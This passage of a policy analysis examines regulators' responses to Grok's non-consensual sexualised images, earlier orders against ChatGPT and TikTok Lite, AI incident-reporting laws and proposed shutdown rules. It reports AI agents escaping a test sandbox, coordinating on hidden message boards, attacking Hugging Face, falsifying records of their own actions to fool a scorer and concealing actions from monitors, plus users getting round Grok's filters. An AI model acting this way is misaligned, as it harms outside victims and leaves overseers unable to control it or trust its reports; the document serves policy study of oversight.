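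X later blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to government sources cited in *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity* (Sam, 2026). India could reasonably count that as compliance. The blocked posts equal about 0.2% of the 1.8 million images in the lower of the two estimates, although that estimate is worldwide and India's notice was not. Deleting accounts may have done more good, because a small number of users made most of the images in the later study.

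### Which step changed behaviour

X's decision to charge for image generation probably reduced the number of images more than any other measure. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept requesting images at the same rate and few others subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by about 78%. Conger and colleagues also report a significant fall.

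Charging doesn't so easily explain why the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10%. A fee discourages requests of every kind, so the share would fall only if paying users asked for different things. They may have done so, because a subscription links their requests to their payment details. AI Forensics infers that X had also installed safeguards. Its second sample dates from 13 and 14 January, and X announced its ban on such edits on the evening of the 14th, so X may have introduced filters before announcing them. The craze may also have been fading on its own.

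It is even harder to say which government prompted the change. X introduced the paid limit a day or two after replying to India, around the time of the Commission's retention order and Ofcom's deadline, and amid worldwide press coverage. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives Ofcom's deadline as 9 January. X also changed Grok everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare countries that had issued demands with countries that hadn't.

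Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after X had introduced the paid limit, so the blocks can't have caused it, though they may have contributed to the wider restrictions four days later. Blocking access in those two countries was unlikely to change what the rest of the world saw. Ofcom's formal investigation also came after the paid limit.

Pressure as a whole very probably contributed to X's decision to restrict the feature. On 3 January Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences, which put the responsibility on users. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. That traffic gave X a commercial reason to leave the feature alone, yet the company restricted it within three days. These events don't show how much of the pressure came from regulators and how much from the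 press, advertisers or victims.

### What the restrictions left open

X's new rules applied mainly to Grok's public account. Gizmodo noted that different rules applied to the Grok tab on X. When X introduced the paid limit, the separate Grok app still let people make pictures without subscribing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). After X widened the restrictions, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to undress him. Grok did so for free in the app, on X's chatbot tab and on the website, which didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

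Reuters tested the product more systematically after X announced its curbs. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts, and how Grok sometimes complied even when they warned that the person in the picture did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and to 29 of 43 in a later round, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. The systems of OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so xAI could not easily argue that refusing was technically impossible. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on Grok's platform.

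Moving the abuse from public threads into a private app reduces harm, because strangers no longer see the picture under the victim's own post and the person who asked for it has to publish it separately. But anyone can still do that, and a victim may not know the picture exists until somebody else finds it.

The wording of X's ban left another gap, since it covered "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later sample, only 5% of the abusive conversations involved a change into swimwear, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. This is consistent with users switching to requests the filter didn't catch, although nobody had coded the December requests in the same way for comparison. Fontana and colleagues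 conclude that a filter has to assess the photo, the request and the result together, because each small edit can look harmless alone.

Stopping production also does not remove images already online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) identify 11 kinds of technology in the supply chain for such images, from training data to payment processors and app stores, and argue that action against one leaves room for another to take its place. They report that people who wanted to make these pictures with Grok were already helping one another in Telegram groups. This is a good argument for acting on several links in the chain, but Grok was unusual because one company controlled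 the model, the chatbot and the network that published the results, so a regulator could cover all three with one order.

### Investigations that outlasted the event

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission could easily apply its platform law everywhere Grok ran. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, so its investigation covered only X. The DSA applied to Grok inside X but not to Grok's own website and apps, according to AI Forensics. X restricted Grok most where these regulators had the most power, but that may be a coincidence, because public images also caused the most embarrassment.

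Ofcom ran an audit of Grok on X with its own test accounts in February and March. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, it had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not yet issued a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom also found a separate fault, that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and X fixed it immediately. That fault was specific, and Ofcom could demonstrate it and check the repair.

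An official in Brussels said on the day the DSA case opened that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The case was still undecided when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) appeared on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although the chatbot was either part of X's service or closely tied to it. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X had filed the reports on time, so it could claim to have complied with the law even though they did not assess the product that caused the harm.

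Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced its existing ones. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week. Her case is strong for X, since the DSA already required X to assess and reduce such risks. But the DSA did not cover Grok's own app and website, so a rule aimed at the tool fills a gap.

A civil court reached a result faster, though still nearly three months after the surge. On 26 March 2026, in a case brought by the Dutch anti-abuse organisation Offlimits, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI, which ran the model, to stop generating undressed images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day.

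### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

Italy had already shown that a regulator can take an AI product off a national market in a day. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, did not tell people it was using their data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day after the order.

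On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April for the order to be lifted. The company had to publish a notice explaining its use of data, state a valid legal basis for that use, and let people object to it and have false information about themselves corrected or erased. It also had to ask users' ages before letting them back in, submit a plan for a proper age check by the end of May, and have the check running by the end of September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after going offline.

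OpenAI did not fully meet every condition. It said that correcting false statements about people was technically impossible and offered to erase them instead. Users only had to confirm that they were adults, or teenagers with a parent's permission, so a child could click the same button. The Garante welcomed the changes and let the service resume while it continued investigating. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over age checks, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The quick order changed the product, while the full legal process took three years and left the authority with no fine.

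The block also shows that users can get round an order even when the company obeys it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting round blocks. The Garante had acted to protect Italians' data, but people who reached ChatGPT through these tools still gave their data to OpenAI. The Garante gained more from the conditions than from the four weeks of blocking, because the conditions stayed in force after the service returned.

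The threat worked because OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so it could not bargain with them for better privacy notices.

### TikTok Lite, 2024

The European Commission's threat of interim measures over the TikTok Lite rewards programme also got a quick result, though not as quick as the Garante's. The case began on 17 April 2024, when the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the risk assessment that the DSA requires a very large platform to complete before launching such a feature.

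TikTok missed the deadline. When the Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April, it demanded the report by the next day and threatened a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties, if TikTok did not comply. It also gave TikTok until 24 April to argue against suspending the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself that day, a week after the first request. The binding promise that closed the case in August, 105 days after it opened, also bars TikTok from launching another programme that would get round the promise.

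The 24-hour deadline was only for producing a document, as was India's 72-hour deadline for X. When TikTok failed to deliver the document, the Commission named a feature, a date and a measure that would follow. India instead granted X an extension. Sinha describes India's tone as more measured than in earlier disputes, partly because X's owner had influence in Washington.

This order prevented the harm that the rewards programme would have caused, but nobody measured how large that harm would have been. The order did not change the main app. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's ordinary design, including endless scrolling, was addictive.

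### What the successful orders had in common

The Italian and TikTok orders each went to one identifiable company with a business in the territory. Each company could comply without rebuilding its product, by turning off either access from one country or a programme that was a few weeks old. Both regulators could impose a fine large enough to matter, and had shown that they were about to act. People could also easily check whether the company had complied, because anyone in Italy could try to open ChatGPT and anyone in France could look for the rewards.

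The Grok demands met only some of these conditions. Regulators could identify the company, and the paid limit shows that X could restrict image generation within hours. But they addressed X about a product that xAI also ran elsewhere, and nobody had defined a sufficient fix. X could announce a ban on revealing clothing in images, and Ofcom could welcome the announcement the next day, while reporters were still getting sexualised pictures from the app.

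These are only two successes, and both companies gave up little. TikTok dropped a new feature in two countries, and OpenAI lost one national market for a month. X would have had to give up a feature that was bringing it record traffic, so a regulator would probably have needed a larger and more immediate penalty to make it comply as quickly. A regulator that wants to repeat the Italian or TikTok result should first ask what the company would lose by complying.

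A regulator could also write a better test. An order could cover edits that sexualise a real person wherever the company offers the model, and require the model to refuse a set of test requests that officials vary and repeat every few days. Nine Reuters reporters ran a small version of this test, and Ofcom's audit shows that a regulator can run one with its own accounts. Testers would miss some abuse, and the company might train its filters on the kinds of request they use, so the regulator would also need a random sample of the product's output, which X refused to give researchers.

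## Getting frontier AI incidents reported in time

Anyone could see Grok's pictures on X, so regulators didn't have to wait for xAI to report the problem. When an AI agent misbehaves during a developer's internal test, the developer may be the only one who knows. Even the victims can miss it, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did. To act during such an event, a regulator needs somebody to report it, and several laws now specify who must report and how soon.

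### What the laws require

| Rule | What to report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in the 24-hour case, any suitable authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
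| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from learning of the incident | A state oversight office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office | None of its own |
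| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Illegal content | "Promptly" | The relevant authorities | Set by other laws |
| China's network incident rules, November 2025 | Network incidents above a damage threshold | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator | Set by other laws |

The American state laws use a narrow definition. California, New York and Illinois, whose SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has to be one of four things:

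- Somebody steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

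A foreign government could copy a model's weights, and the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody got hurt. Illinois and New York set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta (2026) judge in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident. Because events almost never qualify, the shorter deadline will produce few extra reports. No federal law clearly requires a report, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would override the reporting rules of all three states.

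The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't set a number of days for reporting these incidents. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives them two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

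*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's generative AI rules deal with illegal content, so a break-in by an AI agent would more naturally fall under its network incident rules, which require the operator of the affected network to report. That helps when the victim notices first, because it can report an intrusion within hours without knowing who is behind it, but officials would still not know which company to order to stop.

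### When the clock would have started for Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message meant for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such access in late May |
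| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has resumed its hacking tests, and agents rebuild their message board |
| 11 July | Agents first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, having told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
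| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

Hugging Face announced the attack five days after the agents first ran code on its servers, and OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after that. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face when the attack was announced, though the wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI asked if it was affected itself or if Hugging Face was. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

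The date of discovery could plausibly be 26 May, 27 June (when a monitoring tool alerted staff, who then let the test continue) or 20 July. The table shows when each deadline would have expired.

| Deadline | Counted from 26 May | Counted from 27 June | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 29 May | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days | 31 May | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 10 June | 12 July | 4 August |

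If the clock started on 20 July, even a 72-hour deadline could not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack there was over. If it started on 26 May, even California's 15-day deadline would have expired a month before the attack. The length of the deadline matters only if the clock started on the middle date. A five-day report would then have arrived nine days before the attack, while a 15-day report might have arrived one day after it began.

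For an event this fast, a regulator would therefore gain more from hearing about near misses, such as agents reaching the internet without doing damage, than from a shorter deadline. A report in June might still have achieved little. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the developer only has to tell Cal OES when the incident happened, why it qualifies as one and whether the model was in internal use, and add a brief summary. Cal OES can't demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

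The reporting duty might have helped more inside OpenAI. The company says an internal team saw the message board and the internet access in May, but that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant they were. Someone who had to decide by a fixed date whether to file a report would have had a reason to connect the two.

### Was the attack reportable in California?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

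Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, went through its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The category has an exclusion for tests, and the attack happened during one, but that test measured hacking skill in a closed environment and was not designed to provoke a real attack on an outside company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and says that it covers this test. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because it caused no injuries and limited financial harm.

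Better evidence on deception came out 16 days after the hearing. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

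That makes the deception condition easier to satisfy than it looked in July, although the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scoring program rather than people. The third condition remains doubtful. A developer would have had to settle these questions within 15 days, before the investigation that produced the evidence. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a law meant to gather information about incidents shouldn't require the developer to have that information before it reports.

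A regulator who asks a developer what its agents did will get an answer based on logs that the agents may have altered. LawAI wants developers to preserve evidence for five years, and *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, calls for more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent.

The only independent investigation could not determine when OpenAI knew enough to act, which decides when a reporting clock starts. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May, and the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

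### Why a similar attack might escape the EU's rule

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was probably required to, but that a slightly different attack might not have had to be reported.

Their first problem is the definition, which lawmakers wrote for finished AI systems and later applied to models without adapting it. Of the four kinds of harm, only serious harm to property could fit the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers seem to understand "property" here as physical objects. The attack damaged no physical objects, so on the plain wording OpenAI had nothing to report.

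The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model", and the Code of Practice uses similar words. These include breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on one. The phrase itself doesn't make this clear, but the guidelines' examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Neither document binds companies or courts, though the Commission says it will enforce the Act according to its guidelines.

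The Act's scope is harder to fix by interpretation. The Act covers models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. It had publicly released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, two days before agents first ran code at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch think Sol's part in the attack brought the incident under the Act, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too, because the Act requires relevant information about the whole incident.

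If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply. Some lawyers would answer that a model must comply from the start of its development if the company intends to sell it in the EU, but that argument wouldn't cover a model intended only for internal use. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, so some of the riskiest systems fall into this gap.

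Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to read the definition in light of its purpose, which is to tell regulators about dangers they can't otherwise see. That is the better reading, but a company that would rather not report can choose the narrower one and wait for a court to rule. OpenAI's record is mixed. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI did file one about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages, but the Commission would not say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Without that date, outsiders can't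 judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

### What officials did with the information

By the time OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, its agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face and OpenAI had begun shutting down the tests, so officials could only investigate.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's announcement, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (2026), the Commission had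 set up a new 38-person enforcement team in July.

American officials used general powers instead of incident-reporting laws. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state's AI safety law had not required OpenAI to report the attack.

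Governor Gavin Newsom has also ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would cover incidents like this one. LawAI suggests requiring developers to report certain events they can observe directly, whether or not anyone was harmed. These include unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, and a cyberattack by a model acting on its own. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model reached that figure.

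A wider definition has drawbacks. Models often try to cheat on hacking tests, and if every attempt requires a report, Cal OES will receive many reports that it doesn't have the staff to read. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and a quick notice for the most severe, with details to follow once the developer has brought the event under control. Companies might also look less carefully for incidents, since they don't have to report what they haven't found. To counter this, LawAI proposes requiring them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

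### Twenty visa applications

On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them and found no compromised systems, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The next day Anthropic published a report on several incidents without naming the organisations affected.

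The State Department learned of the May application 130 to 160 days after the model submitted it, and of the August ones after 38 to 68 days, depending on the exact submission dates. All three deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, not when the model submits an application. A company reporting on 8 October would have met California's 15-day deadline if it had discovered the applications on or after 23 September, a five-day deadline if on or after 3 October, and a 72-hour deadline if on or after 5 October.

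But none of those laws clearly applied, because nobody was hurt and a model that fills in a public form hasn't broken into anything. The EU's guidelines wouldn't help for the same reason. Even LawAI's proposed list might miss the case, unless the model had bypassed Anthropic's controls to reach the form. LawAI also proposes that developers report anything they consider material to public safety or national security. That rule would be the most likely to catch the case, but it relies on the developer's judgement.

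None of the American state laws requires a developer to tell the victim, who is often best placed to limit the damage. In June, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems already let a company file an incomplete first report and complete it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

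Google had less excuse for waiting. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### A reporting rule made in a day

The White House responded to the visa applications within a day of Anthropic's disclosure. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently formed, gave the news site Axios a statement on 9 October requiring AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents. The Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as an instruction to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour.

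The statement was an ad hoc measure, not an emergency rule, which an agency has to base on a power from Congress, or an emergency order to a named company. It gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty, and reports of it mention no definition of an incident and no statute that would make the obligation binding. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they didn't say what the consequences would be.

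The vague term "rogue behaviour" had the advantage of covering the visa applications and the Hugging Face attack, which the state definitions probably miss, but it left companies to decide what to report. Test models try to cheat far more often than they succeed in reaching an outside system, and a company could reasonably read the demand as covering all attempts or only the successful ones. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

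The Force had also made the demand before it had a system to receive the reports. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches and hacks. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

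A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill may still obey a demand with no legal force. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on controls and audits that Trump has called "morally binding". But it is hard to tell whether the demand produced any reports, because there is no public count and officials can't check compliance with an undefined duty.

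### Penalties and leniency

In mid-November the Force tried a different approach, advising federal agencies to limit for at least 12 months the liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the software company Emergent's news page. Officials reportedly thought that existing standards for regulatory action were outdated and discouraged companies from sharing information.

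A simple calculation shows why leniency could work better than the October demand. Suppose that an incident costs a company L in fines, lawsuits and lost business once it becomes known. If the company keeps quiet, there is a probability p that the incident comes out anyway, and the company then pays L plus a fine F for not reporting. Leniency removes a share s of L for companies that report. Reporting costs (1 − s)L, and keeping quiet costs p(L + F) on average, so reporting is cheaper when

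p > (1 − s)L / (L + F)

Take an incident with L = $10 million, and treat a euro as a dollar.

| Policy | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|
| No fine and no leniency, as in the October demand | 100%, so never |
| Maximum SB 53 fine for a first violation, $1 million | 91% |
| EU fine of €15 million | 40% |
| No fine, but leniency removes half the cost | 50% |
| No fine, but leniency removes 90% of the cost | 10% |

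Many incidents probably have a low chance of being exposed. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent ones from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, but outsiders can't count the incidents that stayed secret. California's fine looks far too small to persuade a company to report an incident if it expects a large loss from doing so and cares only about money. But companies also care about their reputation for honesty, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed incidents that no law clearly required them to.

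Arnold and Llerena write that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Several researchers support some form of leniency, which would address this problem. GovAI recommends a pilot, Bastians and Herbosch point to the protection that aviation gives people who report, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed liability protection in 2024.

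The main argument against leniency is that liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. OpenAI would have had less reason to secure its tests beforehand if it could have avoided most of the cost of the Hugging Face attack by reporting it. The model leaves this out because it starts after the incident.

Aviation limits that risk by attaching conditions. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Emergent's account of the Force's advice includes no reporting deadline or exclusions like these. Without a deadline, a company could wait months, report when a journalist started asking questions, and still expect lenient treatment.

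Federal agencies also can't waive claims by states or victims. California sued OpenAI within days of the advice, and a company deciding whether to report will include such lawsuits in L. In the example, if states and private plaintiffs make up half of the $10 million, even complete federal leniency would make reporting cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. The advice doesn't bind the agencies either. Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Force and also chairs the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

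Leniency and penalties would work better together. China's network incident rules allow authorities to go easier on an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time, and to punish late or concealed reports more heavily when they lead to serious harm. The Force, whose 120 days end on 12 February 2027, could copy the conditions on precautions and timing in its advice to agencies. Fines for failing to report would need an act of Congress or an agency that already has the power to impose them.

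## Deciding in advance when an AI model must be paused or shut down

Officials who learn of a dangerous model in time still need the power to stop it and a plan for using that power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a rule written for the purpose. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the department put export controls on both after it heard that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Without them, the model would find weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. The department lifted the controls later that month.

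Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). She wanted Congress to write the rules instead.

### Why write the rule first

The most obvious reason to decide in advance is speed. On 16 March 2020 the American market breaker stopped trading one second after the opening because the halt was automatic. AI has no measure like the S&P 500 that everyone accepts and software can check every second, so a person will usually have to judge whether events meet the trigger. A rule still saves officials from searching old statutes for a power, or applying an export law to a service that Americans and foreigners use side by side.

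Predictability matters most to the people who depend on a model. A hospital or software firm that knows the grounds for a halt and its maximum length can decide how much to spend on a second supplier. Without that information, Anthropic's customers could only wait for news in June.

A rule set in advance also gives companies time to build and test the systems they need to comply. The June order was narrowly written, but in practice it applied to everyone because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A single rehearsal would have exposed that problem.

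Favouritism is harder to judge. A month after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the main official responses were investigations and a lawsuit. There may be good reasons for the difference. Anyone could use Fable 5, whereas OpenAI was already shutting down its tests by the time outsiders knew whose agents were responsible. But without published criteria, nobody can check whether officials treated the two companies alike, and a company that suspects political bias has no standard to cite.

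### What can go wrong with a rule

Legislators tend to base triggers on the last disaster. The large number of sexualised images Grok produced would not have met the trigger in either of the House bills discussed below, or in Anthropic's draft. Those triggers mostly concern death, large financial damage and models that escape control, whereas Grok was doing what users told it to do.

Thresholds also drift, even if nobody tries to game them. One of the House bills, the Kill Switch Act, covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, an unchanged model can fall below that threshold. The early market triggers had the opposite problem, because they were fixed in points and tightened as the Dow rose. The other House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, which doesn't move with prices. But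 better training methods let developers get more out of the same computation, and the bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

A known threshold for pausing or shutting down a model can provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent, much like the magnet effect in markets, where traders rush to sell before an expected trading halt. A developer who expects such an order could publish the model's weights the same day.

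Officials could also abuse a shutdown power. An official who can switch off a company's main product at short notice may be able to extract concessions without issuing an order. Broad definitions make this easier. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model that conceals an action from a monitoring mechanism has caused a "covered incident", even if no one was harmed. OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified their own records. If agents outside tests behave even slightly like this, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would hold the power, could find an incident at most large developers and choose which one to act on.

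Officials can also fail in the other direction, by never using a power, as Canada's election panel has never announced an incident.

Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to acting without a rule. The June controls could also have been a false alarm or a political choice, and a written standard would have made either easier to detect. The exception is the objection about unforeseen events, which is a reason to leave officials some general power alongside the specific one. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, emergency orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from a repeat of the June controls, at least if the government is honest about its grounds, but it would leave officials without a fallback when a danger doesn't fit the definition.

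### The proposals

None of the American proposals is law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill has been in the Homeland Security Committee since. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise it lapses and somebody has to reintroduce it, though by then Lieu will be part of the leadership of a Democratic House.

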